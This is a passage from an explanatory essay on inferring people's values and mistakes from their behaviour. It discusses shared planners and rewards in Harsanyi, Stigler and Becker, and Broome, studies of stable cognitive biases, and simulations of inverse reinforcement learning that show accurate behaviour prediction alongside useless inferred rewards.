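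The scheme assumes a common link between internal states and attitudes, which is not the same as a common planner. The defective calculator stores the same number as the others but does something different with it. Similarly, a person might have an ordinary desire but act on it in an unusual way, which is a difference in planner. So the argument would let an observer say that an exceptional person is making an error if the observer could tell which internal state the person was in, but behaviour alone doesn't show that.

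Lewis also requires that exceptions be rare. He notes that people might differ so much in their hardware that the relevant kind contained only Karl and some of his possible counterparts. He does not expect this, but thinks individual differences could force us to interpret each person separately.

### Reading other people's goals

People infer one another's goals quickly and often agree about them. Cognitive scientists describe this as *inverse planning*. The observer assumes that people choose actions likely to achieve their goals, and reasons backwards from the actions to the goals. In a version called the *naive utility calculus*, the observer assumes that people weigh the rewards of an action against its costs. If Ben walks past the nearest canteen to eat at a distant one, we infer that he likes the distant one enough to make up for the walk. In the simplest form of these accounts, the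 observer uses the same model of action for everybody.

People often agree in their judgements of each other's preferences and irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give one such assumption, so obvious that we would hardly think to state it: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and this is not a good thing.

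But people could all use these same assumptions about action to judge others and still act very differently themselves, just as people can agree that a singer is out of tune without being equally good at singing. Agreement about irrationality may even count against a shared planner. If Ana and a third diner, Cara, agree that Ben is unusually irrational, they agree that his planner differs from other people's.

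The inference from shared judgements to shared planners would be stronger if people understood others by imagining what they themselves would do in the same situation. Each observer would then use their own planner as the model, and similar judgements might indicate similar planners. But the judgements people usually make are too coarse to show whether their planners match. Suppose that Ana's β is 1, Ben's is 0.18, and both see Cara pick dish A on 90% of days. If each assumes that Cara has the same β as they do, Ana infers that Cara prefers A by 2.2 units, and Ben infers about 12. Both conclude that Cara prefers A, and the difference would show only if someone asked them how strongly.

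Nor does it help that people predict each other fairly well, since a model can predict well and still mistake errors for values.

Disagreement between judges is also weak evidence about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Miller attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, not to cognitive differences. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 2001 review that is more relevant because it concerns reasoning itself. In it, Richard Nisbett and colleagues argue that East Asians tend to reason more from context and relationships, and Westerners more from categories and formal logic. If they are right, people in the two groups may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so their planners differ. These are differences between averages, though,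 and they need not affect every kind of choice.

### Respect for what people choose

People in authority have often mistaken unfamiliar ways of life for ignorance. An observer who attributes every difference to values at least has no such excuse for overriding anyone. This matters, especially when the observer has power over a minority with unusual tastes.

However, it is a reason to act in a certain way, not evidence about what people want. Davidson warns against confusing charity in his sense with the moral advice to view other people's attitudes sympathetically. We can follow that advice only after we have largely worked out what their attitudes are.

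The shared-planner assumption isn't always respectful either. A helper who mistakes Ben's usual choice for his preference, and orders it every day, leaves him worse off than one who lets him choose. Letting him choose respects him under both readings and doesn't require a theory of his planner. People also describe some of their own behaviour as mistaken. The student who missed a deadline could reasonably resent an observer who insisted that they had wanted to miss it.

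Acting on a mistaken inference can make people's errors worse. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day. Five features of a video match the user's preferences more or less closely, and five others, such as cliffhangers, match the user's irrational weaknesses. The chance that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video and their weaknesses. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², so it depends only on their preferences. Zero is the value of doing something else.

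When a system that knew everything about its users chose the video they were most likely to finish, they finished it about 77% of the time but ended up 2.4 units worse off than if they had done something else. When a system chose the video closest to their preferences, they finished it only about 46% of the time but ended up about 3 units better off.

The two distances play the same role in the formula for watching, so no one could tell from viewing records which features people valued. An observer who assumed that people watch what they like would treat all ten features as values and recommend the same videos as the first system. The size of the harm depends on the simulation's premise that five of the features are worthless to the user. If some users really enjoyed cliffhangers, the second system would deprive them of something they valued.

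### How much people differ in bias

If people differed only in their values and in random lapses, someone's errors on one kind of problem would not predict their errors on another. Hitchcock (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested this. They gave the same people four types of reasoning test and found a modest but highly significant correlation between scores on every pair of tests except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation. So the mistakes were not all random, and some people reasoned better than others across tests. A defender of the shared planner could reply that some people cared less about the tests and tried less hard, which would be a difference in reward.

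General intelligence explains only a small part of these differences. An article from the British Psychological Society, *What intelligence tests miss*, gives correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so intelligence accounts for roughly 4 to 12% of the variation. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021) also describes a reliable correlation that leaves part of the variation unexplained.

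*Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) tested whether such differences last by measuring 25 biases in 845 American adults in 2014 and again in 2017. The biases included present bias, overconfidence, the gambler's fallacy and errors about how interest compounds. On average, 43% of people showed a given bias in the first round and 42% in the second. An average of 73% had the same result for a given bias both times, but chance can produce similar agreement when a bias is common. If 82% of people showed a bias in each round, and chance alone decided who did, about 70% would have the same result twice.

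Rank correlations are more informative, because they show whether the people who were most biased in 2014 were still the most biased in 2017. They averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.59. Measurement error lowers such correlations, so Stango and Zinman predicted each bias from the person's other biases, assuming that the errors in different measures are unrelated. This raised the average to about 0.80. The higher figure describes only the part of each bias that the other biases predict, which may be more stable than the rest.

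Excluding people who seemed to put less effort into the survey hardly changed the uncorrected correlations. This makes the reply about effort less plausible, although the researchers paid people for performing correctly on only one of the tasks.

But a stable difference is not necessarily a difference in planner. The uncorrected correlations for standard measures of patience and risk aversion, which economists usually treat as tastes, were similar, at around 0.30 and 0.40. Stango and Zinman count a pattern as a bias if it departs from a classical benchmark, and choosing that benchmark requires a normative assumption. People might well defend a strong dislike of losses as a taste, though few would defend an arithmetical error about interest that way. *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020), a companion paper, reports that people with better cognitive skills showed less of most biases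 but more loss aversion and more ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown odds). This gives some reason to suspect that these two are tastes, although clever people can also share an error.

The companion paper grouped the biases into 17 types and found that the median person showed 10 of them. Almost everyone showed several, and nobody showed all 17. Two people with 10 biases each could share as few as three. The average correlation between biases was only 0.13, or 0.25 within groups of related ones. A common planner that included every typical bias would therefore attribute to most people some errors they don't make.

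Education doesn't seem to sort people into groups similar enough to assume a shared planner within each, since biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated. In the study of stability, demographics, cognitive skills, personality, patience and risk aversion together explained on average only 6% of the variation in each bias.

Giving everyone the same basic planner with a few adjustable settings may be more realistic. The journal version of the companion paper reduces 20 measures of bias and of risk and time preferences to four underlying factors. An observer could then describe each person's way of deciding with four numbers instead of a single β or a separate planner. But the factors summarise answers to survey tasks, so the observer would still need a model of how they affect other choices.

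### A bias that everyone has

Some biases appear to be widespread. The British Psychological Society article reports that when experiments show different versions of a problem to different people, more intelligent groups are about as susceptible as others to framing, anchoring and several other classic effects. This is better evidence for a common planner than the philosophical arguments provide, though it is evidence for a biased one.

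Observers who assume that the common planner is rational will treat such a bias as a value. A well-known example is the *Allais paradox*. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a value of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the value of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the value of $5 million. The second choice implies the opposite, so no values for the three prizes can make both choices maximise expected utility.

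An observer who assumes that planner can still explain the choices by adding a term to the reward, such as the pain of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain fortune. People may really care about avoiding that pain, or they may be giving too much weight to certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which found that people disagreed about which answers were rational and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

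For a simpler case, suppose that everyone in the canteen has a β of 1 but chooses as if the dish at the top of the menu were worth 1 unit more than it is. The canteen always puts dish A at the top. Ana and Ben pick it 90% and 60% of the time, as before, and the observer assumes a common planner that leaves out the effect of the menu.

| | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred preference for A | 2.197 | 0.405 | 1.792 |
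| True preference for A | 1.197 | −0.595 | 1.792 |

The observer correctly infers how much Ana and Ben differ, because the error is the same for both and cancels out, but wrongly concludes that Ben prefers A. If a helper always ordered A for him, he would get about 0.6 units less from each lunch than if the helper always ordered B. The observer makes the same mistake about everyone who prefers B by less than 1 unit. The observer would not discover the mistake by watching more people at this canteen, because they all have the same bias. Nor would the observer discover it by assuming a shared reward, because the common reward would then include the attraction of the top dish.

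Changing the order of the menu would help. With B at the top, Ana would pick A about 55% of the time and Ben about 17%. Averaging each person's log-odds over the two orders gives their true preferences, provided that the observer treats the menu's effect as a bias. But the observer must first think to test for it, and is least likely to if they share the bias. Some researchers try to avoid this difficulty by learning the common planner, including its biases, from people whose rewards they already know.

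## Reasons to assume common values

One way to learn a planner is to observe people whose rewards are already known. Observers often feel they know other people's rewards, because nearly everyone seems to want health, company and enough money. Some economists went further and argued for a shared reward. John Harsanyi did so because he wanted to compare how well off different people are, and George Stigler and Gary Becker because they thought economists who explain behaviour by differences in taste give up too early.

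### The similarity postulate

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that we all compare other people's utilities, for example when we give a spare Mozart ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most, although we have direct access only to our own feelings. Utilitarians need these comparisons too, because they want to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare and cannot add up units that mean different things for different people.

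If everyone had the same reward, you could simply ask what the ticket would be worth to you. People plainly differ in taste, so Harsanyi assumed something subtler, the *similarity postulate*: once we allow for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, people's basic reactions to a situation are much the same. He sketched the argument in 1955 and set it out more fully in a 1977 book. In slightly changed notation, the welfare of person i in position A is

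Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Cᵢ),

where Cᵢ lists the characteristics, due to genes, education and experience, that explain how i's tastes differ from other people's. V represents the psychological laws that turn characteristics into tastes. Because Cᵢ contains everything that makes people differ, V is the same for everyone.

Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and will make serious errors, especially about people from other cultures, but a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He allows that if some people say they love an esoteric kind of abstract art that you can't enjoy despite your best efforts, you may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. An observer faces the same question when deciding whether people have different values or are making an error.

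Since nobody can calculate V, Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, recommends imagining whether we would rather be in one person's position with that person's attitudes, or in another's position with theirs. The answers are *extended preferences*. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena's ordinary preference is between eating meat and eating fish herself. Her extended preferences also compare eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. If everyone ranked such alternatives the same way, we could use the common ranking to judge who is better off.

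Nobody can choose to become someone else, so choices cannot directly reveal extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman reply that people often prefer things they cannot bring about. For example, someone with an incurable illness would prefer to be well. This defends the concept well, but an observer of behaviour still lacks the data to check whether people's extended preferences agree.

### Common tastes and accumulated skill

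*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) makes the bolder claim that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. The reason is mainly methodological. An economist who assumes common tastes has to look for differences in prices or incomes, about which economic theory makes predictions, instead of accepting taste as the explanation for a difference in behaviour. On this view, travellers who trade time against money differently might differ in income, or in what they could do with the time they save.

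To make the claim plausible, Stigler and Becker distinguish what people buy from what they ultimately want. Households combine goods, time and skill to produce the things they value. For example, people who hear more good music come to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in taste. Stigler and Becker say that people want music *appreciation*, which they produce from listening time and skill. Skill grows with education and past listening, so people get more appreciation from each hour even though their tastes stay the same.

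Suppose everyone has 10 free hours a week and the same reward, 2√M + Z, where M is units of appreciation and Z is hours spent on anything other than listening. An hour of listening produces S units of appreciation, where S is the person's skill. Someone who listens for t hours gets a reward of 2√(St) + 10 − t, which is highest when t = S.

| | Skill | Time needed per unit of appreciation | Hours of listening | Appreciation |
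|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 60 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Experienced listener | 4 | 15 minutes | 4 | 16 |

An observer who recorded only the hours would conclude that the experienced listener likes music more, although the two have the same reward.

The full model also includes the skill that listening builds for later. This lowers the true cost of appreciation, most of all for young people, who have more years to use the skill. But greater skill does not always mean more listening. In the example, cutting the cost to a quarter raises the amount of appreciation sixteenfold. If it only doubled the amount, the experienced listener would need just half an hour of listening.

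Stigler and Becker reverse the argument for heroin, because past use reduces the euphoria that a dose produces. Suppose the effect of a dose halves, and the user cuts their euphoria from 4 units to 3. They now need 6 doses instead of 4, so their drug use rises without any change in taste. This happens only if the demand for euphoria responds weakly to its cost, so Stigler and Becker predict that a tax will reduce addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods relatively little.

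In this theory people share both a planner and a reward. They can still act differently because their environments differ, if we count a person's skill as part of their environment. But an observer could equally leave skill out and say that the beginner's reward from t hours of music is 2√t and the experienced listener's is 4√t, which would predict the same hours of listening. Lessons that raised the beginner's skill to 4 would not distinguish the two accounts either, because someone who believes that lessons change tastes would also expect the beginner to then listen for four hours.

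Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising is less useful for telling values from errors. They treat an advertisement as a fall in price because it makes people believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product supplies more of what they want. If an advertisement deceives Ben, his purchase then looks like a sensible response to a lower price. A helper would have to separate what the product gives Ben from what he thinks it gives him.

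Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they defend it by its results. They leave a large difference unexplained, saying that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their argument gives researchers a good reason to look for hidden differences in cost before appealing to taste, but it is a much weaker reason for a helper to order Ana's favourite dish for Ben.

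### When sharing has no content

Anyone can make a shared reward fit by changing what the reward depends on. Take any group of people with rewards Rᵢ and define

R*(x, i) = Rᵢ(x),

where x is an option and i is the person. Everyone now has the same reward, R*. Ana's preference for dish A and Ben's for dish B are two entries in one function, and no behaviour could ever count against it. The same trick works for planners. If we define p*(R, i) = pᵢ(R), a careful person and a careless one share a planner that is careful for one of them and careless for the other.

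A shared reward of this kind is useless because Ben's choices reveal only the entries for Ben. Unlike in the two-district example, they don't help an observer learn Ana's reward.

Harsanyi's V depends on characteristics instead of names, which is an improvement only if the list of characteristics is limited. Suppose an observer announces in advance that everyone has a β of 1 and that people's preference for dish A over dish B rises linearly with their years of eating spicy food. Ana has ten years' experience and a reward gap of 2.197. Ben has two years' experience and a gap of −0.847. A third diner with six years' experience should then have a gap of 0.675 and pick A about 66% of the time. If this diner picks it 20% of the time, the claim is false. But if the observer may respond by adding childhood meals to the list, then mood, then genes, eventually no two people will have the same characteristics,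 and the list will identify each person just as a name would.

Assuming that a population shares a reward or a planner rules something out only if the observer decides, before seeing the choices, what the reward and the planner may depend on. Stigler and Becker partly meet this condition because they tie skill to education, age and past consumption, which researchers can measure. They would not meet it if they inferred skill only from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

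Even with a fixed list of characteristics, the observer needs a normative assumption to decide whether each one belongs in the reward or in the planner. For example, the observer might assume that a reward can depend on hunger or allergies but not on a dish's position on the menu.

### Causes and objects of preference

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm explicitly recommended putting the causes of people's different preferences into a shared reward. He argued that any difference between two people's preferences must have a cause, and that their preferences become identical if we include this cause among the things they have preferences about. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) replies that Kolm confuses what people rank with what explains their ranking.

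Broome imagines someone who cares about comfort, c, and excitement, e, and whose concern for comfort grows with age, t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and natural logarithms, U rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60. If we multiply the formula by 100/t, it still ranks comfort and excitement the same way at every age, but the result falls from 9.63 to 6.55. We can't tell from either formula whether the person is better off older or would like to be, because age only determines which preferences they have.

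Harsanyi's V has the same defect. It is a single function, but it contains a separate ranking for each set of characteristics and no way to compare these rankings. So even a complete explanation of why Ana and Ben want different things would not show that they share a reward.

The objection also affects how we value music lessons. In the numerical example, raising a beginner's skill from 1 to 4 raises their total reward from 11 to 14, so lessons are worth having if their drawbacks total less than 3 units. This assumes that skill affects only how much appreciation an hour produces. If lessons instead give the beginner a new taste for music, the two totals come from different reward functions, and the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of the lessons.

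Broome also gives a counterexample to common extended preferences. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Describing the upbringing that produced each set of values would not make the two people agree, since Broome's own upbringing still affects how he ranks both lives. Harsanyi asks us to set our own attitudes aside as far as we can, much as a historian sets aside political views. But if Broome stopped valuing knowledge and the adviser stopped valuing wealth, it is unclear what either would use to rank the two lives.

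Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's work. If you took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of your own personality would remain, so how good this would be for you is how good Ben's life is for Ben. The answer does not depend on who imagines it, so fully rational and informed people should agree. Broome accepts most of this but doubts that every pair of lives has a correct ranking, because lives contain different kinds of good and there may be no fact about how much wealth makes up for a loss of knowledge. Someone who thinks that welfare consists only of happiness could reject this doubt. But the common standard would then come from a theory of welfare, not from people's preferences.

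Later writers disagree about how much of Harsanyi's idea to keep. Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but replaces empathy (imagining being another person) with sympathy (caring about another person for that person's sake). One reason is that there are limits to who a person could have been. Greaves and Lederman think the idea of preferring to be someone else makes sense despite those limits. If we can understand a deluded man's belief that he is David Hume, we can also understand a wish to be Hume. But they agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ.

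They show that such differences can be serious. Suppose that Ana and Ben each prefer dish A to dish B for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including them, would rather be Ana eating B than Ben eating A, and would rather be Ben eating B than Ana eating A. If we respect both people's preferences about their own lunch and all unanimous preferences, we get a circle:

- Ana with A is better off than Ana with B.
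- Ana with B is better off than Ben with A.
- Ben with A is better off than Ben with B.
- Ben with B is better off than Ana with A.

We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to accept Ben's own ranking of lunches for Ben, and Ana's for Ana. Greaves and Lederman see nothing in ordinary rationality that requires this. Someone with a low opinion of a banker's values might prefer not to satisfy them if she ever came to hold them. We could instead require rational preferences to match the facts about welfare. But then we are explaining welfare by rational preferences and rational preferences by welfare, unless we allow rational people to disagree, in which case hardly any two people's welfare will be comparable. These objections seem decisive against deriving a common reward from preferences alone, but they leave open whether people want similar things.

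### Common ends and different means

Harsanyi thought that people largely share their basic desires but not their preferences. His list of basic desires includes comfort, security, freedom, health, suitable work, love, knowledge and beauty. Two people who both want suitable work may still prefer different jobs. Two people who both care about work and family may divide their time differently because they give the two different weights, so people can share basic desires and still have different rewards.

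People who give the same weights to ends can still prefer different means. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Miriam, who values a flu vaccination only because she does not want flu. If having flu has a value of −10 units for her and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccination is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to her. A neighbour who dislikes flu just as much, but thinks that the risk falls only to 19%, values it at 0.1 units. If the trouble of going to the appointment has a value of −0.5 units for each of them, Miriam goes and the neighbour does not. An observer who assumes that people value vaccination for its own sake will conclude that the two have opposite values.

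An observer who knows someone's ends can also predict preferences that person has never shown. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having seen this cousin deal with scorpions. We assume a lot about strangers in this way, and we are surely right to. But this example concerns bodily safety, on which almost everyone agrees, so we can infer little from it about whether people would give up the same amount of freedom for the same amount of comfort.

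A shared reward is more plausible when it describes more general ends, but it is also less informative. Almost everyone wants a good life, but an observer who knows only this cannot choose someone's lunch. To get from general ends to particular choices, the observer needs to know how well each option serves each end and how much weight each person gives that end.

A means can also become an end. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who first studies mathematics because engineers need it and later finds it interesting in itself. If the student then chose a harder mathematics course of no use to an engineer, an observer who still treated mathematics as only a means would wrongly call the choice a mistake.

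### Using known values to find mistakes

If an observer already knows what someone wants, a surprising choice can be evidence of an error. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies. The shopper may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have taken the wrong can. Suppose that people who like anchovies pick them up half the time, and people who dislike them do so by mistake 3% of the time. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the shopper likes anchovies, the chance of a mistake is about 6%. If the observer has good reason to think there is only a 2% chance, the chance of a mistake is about 75%.

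The conclusion depends largely on the prior, though repeated choices can outweigh it. If the shopper picks up anchovies again on another day, and any errors on the two days are independent, the chance that both choices were mistakes falls to about 15%. If a wrong shelf label caused both errors, the second choice adds little evidence.

Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their *informed preferences*, the preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. For example, if Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than A, his informed preference is for A. We can be confident of this because we know that Ron wants to recover and that A is the better treatment, and we didn't infer either fact from his choice of medicine.

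Harsanyi suggests two ways to discover informed preferences. One is to look at the person's other preferences. If Ron does not know that an option has important advantages by his own standards and no significant drawbacks, he would probably choose it once he knew. This method does not assume that he shares anyone else's reward. The other, which does assume common values, is to look at what knowledgeable people choose, as some market studies do with experts. Harsanyi makes an exception to it for people who cannot benefit in the usual way, such as those who find it very hard to keep friends.

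Caviar shows why the observer has to describe the options carefully. Many people enjoy it only after training their palate. Harsanyi says that a beginner's informed preference is for eating caviar with a trained palate, not for eating it now. A helper who copied the experts' choice and served caviar to a beginner would be wrong to assume that the beginner had made a mistake by not choosing it.

Harsanyi also limits what counts as a mistake in choosing a career. If a gifted young man becomes a historian instead of a mathematician, an outsider may reasonably say that he has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But if the young man does not care whether mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, the outsider cannot call his choice wrong on that ground.

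Harsanyi is less careful about the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. He thinks that the more pointless behaviour looks, the more likely it is to result from a psychological disturbance and not a genuine preference. This may often be true, but it follows the same reasoning as the 75% estimate for the anchovies, and anyone who reasons this way would probably judge a person who really belongs to the 2% to be mistaken.

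## Simulated demonstrators with known values and known errors

An observer can rarely check whether a real person has made a mistake, because nobody has an independent record of what the person wanted. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the demonstrator's reward and planner, gives the inference method only the resulting behaviour, and compares the inferred reward with the true one. Simulation can therefore show whether a method works when its assumptions hold and how badly it fails when they don't, but it can't show which assumptions hold for people.

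### Learning a planner instead of assuming one

Shah and colleagues used simulation to test whether a method could learn a demonstrator's biases from data. Their demonstrators moved around 14×14 grids with walls. Seven squares in each grid had a positive or negative reward, and every step had some chance of slipping sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, and five had a bias:

- A naive hyperbolic discounter stops at a smaller reward on the way to a large one.
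- A sophisticated one takes a longer, riskier route to avoid the smaller reward.
- A myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and may never notice the largest reward.
- An overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties.
- An underconfident demonstrator overestimates that chance and makes long detours.

Adding Boltzmann noise to all six produced another six demonstrators.

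The researchers used 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a grid and a reward and returns a policy. Its structure imitates a standard algorithm for finding the best policy. All of a demonstrator's tasks shared one network, but each task had its own reward. The impossibility theorem implies that sharing a planner is not enough to identify the rewards, so they tried two further assumptions.

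The first assumption was that some rewards are known. The researchers trained the network to model the demonstrator's planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then froze it and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour in the other 1,000 tasks. The second assumption was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, without using any of the demonstrator's behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies.

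They scored each inferred reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that policy earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or a Boltzmann agent and kept the network fixed while inferring rewards. The first two columns below show averages of the scores they report for individual demonstrators.

| Planner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
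|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But among demonstrators without noise, five of whom were biased, assuming optimality did as well as learning. Much of the overall advantage therefore came from handling noise rather than from correcting bias. The clearest exceptions were the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom knowing some rewards raised scores from about 75–77% under the Boltzmann assumption to almost 99%.

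Bias mattered so little partly because of how the researchers scored the rewards. Shah told Filan that success depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator who reaches that square by a foolish route still reveals where it is. In the canteen, this would be like checking whether a helper orders Ben the right dish without checking the estimate of how much he prefers it.

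The network also introduced errors. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, they obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward for an optimal demonstrator, compared with 86.9% when they learned the network from known rewards. The exact planner also scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it was the wrong planner for all of them. For the optimal demonstrator with added noise, however, it scored only 8.7%. So an exact planner that ignored bias did better than a learned one, but ignoring noise could make the results very poor. With a better network than the one available in 2019, the learned planner might outperform the exact one that ignores bias.

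### Good predictions and worthless values

Shah and colleagues also ran the second method without its near-optimal start, so the network and the rewards only had to reproduce behaviour. They tested how often each version predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator.

| Planner | Actions predicted | Reward obtained |
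|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned without that start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Exact optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The version that recovered the most value was the worst at predicting actions, and the best predictor recovered almost none. All the prediction scores are fairly low, partly because several actions are often equally good and a planner can choose a different one from the demonstrator's. These ties may explain why the exact planner predicted so badly, but they cannot explain why the best predictor inferred a useless reward.

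This happens because the method only requires the network and the reward to predict choices correctly as a pair. Suppose a network learns to choose the dish whose number is closest to 5, and the method gives dish A the number 5 and dish B the number 9. The pair correctly predicts that Ana will choose A, but a helper who treats the numbers as rewards will bring her B. If the network's encoding is unrelated to what people want, maximising the numbers will do no better than chance. Shah explained to Filan that chance meant a score near zero in these grids because good and bad squares roughly balanced. A complete reversal of the demonstrator's values would have scored far below zero. The average was also 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with any of them.

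This is a serious problem for validating inferred values by prediction. Testing a model on new cases is the usual safeguard against overfitting, and this model scored highest on such a test. The test did not expose the error because it used the learned planner and the learned reward together, whereas a helper keeps the reward and replaces the person's planner with a better one.

Many different rewards would fit even a perfect record of behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that some methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily. Others minimise the expected loss under a prior over rewards, but the paper argues that the most popular prior is biased.

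The second method depended on the assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want. This assumption entered only through the network's starting point, and Filan objected that its strength would depend on incidental settings such as training time. Shah agreed that penalising departures from an optimal planner would probably be easier to control. With either approach, the researcher has to decide how far from optimal a person may be.

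### Learning errors from known goals

Recent work has used simulated demonstrators with known rewards to study specific errors and habits. *GRAIL* (2026) considers agents that can reach a goal by several equally short routes but habitually take one of them. A method that assumes only that the agent is optimal treats these routes alike, so it can fail to tell which goal the agent is heading for. *GRAIL* learned the habits from ten simulated journeys to each of two goals, which had to be labelled with their goals. It could then distinguish the goals after observing 20 to 40% of a journey.

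Some errors stay hidden even when the reward is known. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road. The drivers get 100 units for reaching their destination, lose 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lose 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty, but it may make them slip into something else. Whether a driver notices an object depends on how useful noticing it is and on a personal bias, such as a tendency, learned in a warm climate, to overlook ice.

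The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to infer the biases from 125 journeys each. They could estimate a tendency to ignore cones fairly well, but a tendency to ignore parked cars much less accurately. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that most drivers notice one whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behavior. An observer who learns people's planners from tasks with known rewards may therefore miss a bias that has little effect in those tasks, then mistake its effects for values in a task where it matters.

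Other work partly relaxes what the observer must assume about the planner. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes seemingly irrational behaviour to imperfect memory and infers the memory from actions. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning, and notes that earlier methods, including those that learn a person's errors, treat the policy as fixed. While someone is learning, their planner may change even within a month.

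### From one demonstrator to many people

Shah and colleagues assumed that a single demonstrator uses the same planner for every task. They never mixed the myopic demonstrator's policies with the overconfident demonstrator's. The mathematics would look the same if every policy came from a different person, because each task already has its own reward. But assuming that different people share a planner would be much stronger. The researchers already considered the assumption strong for one person, who may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

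Suppose an observer knows that everyone in a training group prefers dish A to dish B by 1 unit. Half of them are careless, with a β of 0.5, and pick A 62% of the time. The other half are careful, with a β of 3, and pick A 95% of the time. The group as a whole picks A about 79% of the time, so fitting one Boltzmann planner to everyone gives a β of about 1.31. The observer then applies this planner to a new pair of dishes, C and D, without knowing what anyone wants. If everyone prefers C to D by 1 unit, the observer infers a gap of 0.38 for the careless people and 2.29 for the careful ones. The careful people's preference for C appears six times as strong, although the two halves differ only in β.

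Here the inferred gaps at least have the right sign. But suppose half of the group were systematically biased towards the dish at the top of the menu and the other half were not. A common correction would be too small for the first half and too large for the second, and the inferred gaps could have the wrong sign for people with weak preferences.

Learning a separate planner for each person would avoid this but would need tasks with known rewards for everyone, and 7,000 tasks per person is infeasible. Shah and colleagues suggest learning a prior over planners instead, so that a few tasks might be enough to infer a new person's planner. Filan mentioned that tasks with known rewards could be created by paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, however they feel about money. But the Allais paradox suggests that many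 people do not maximise expected utility, so treating these rewards as known would require an assumption about the planner.

### One reward and unequal skill

Researchers who assume that everyone shares the same reward don't need to know in advance what people want, but they have to work out who is good at getting it.

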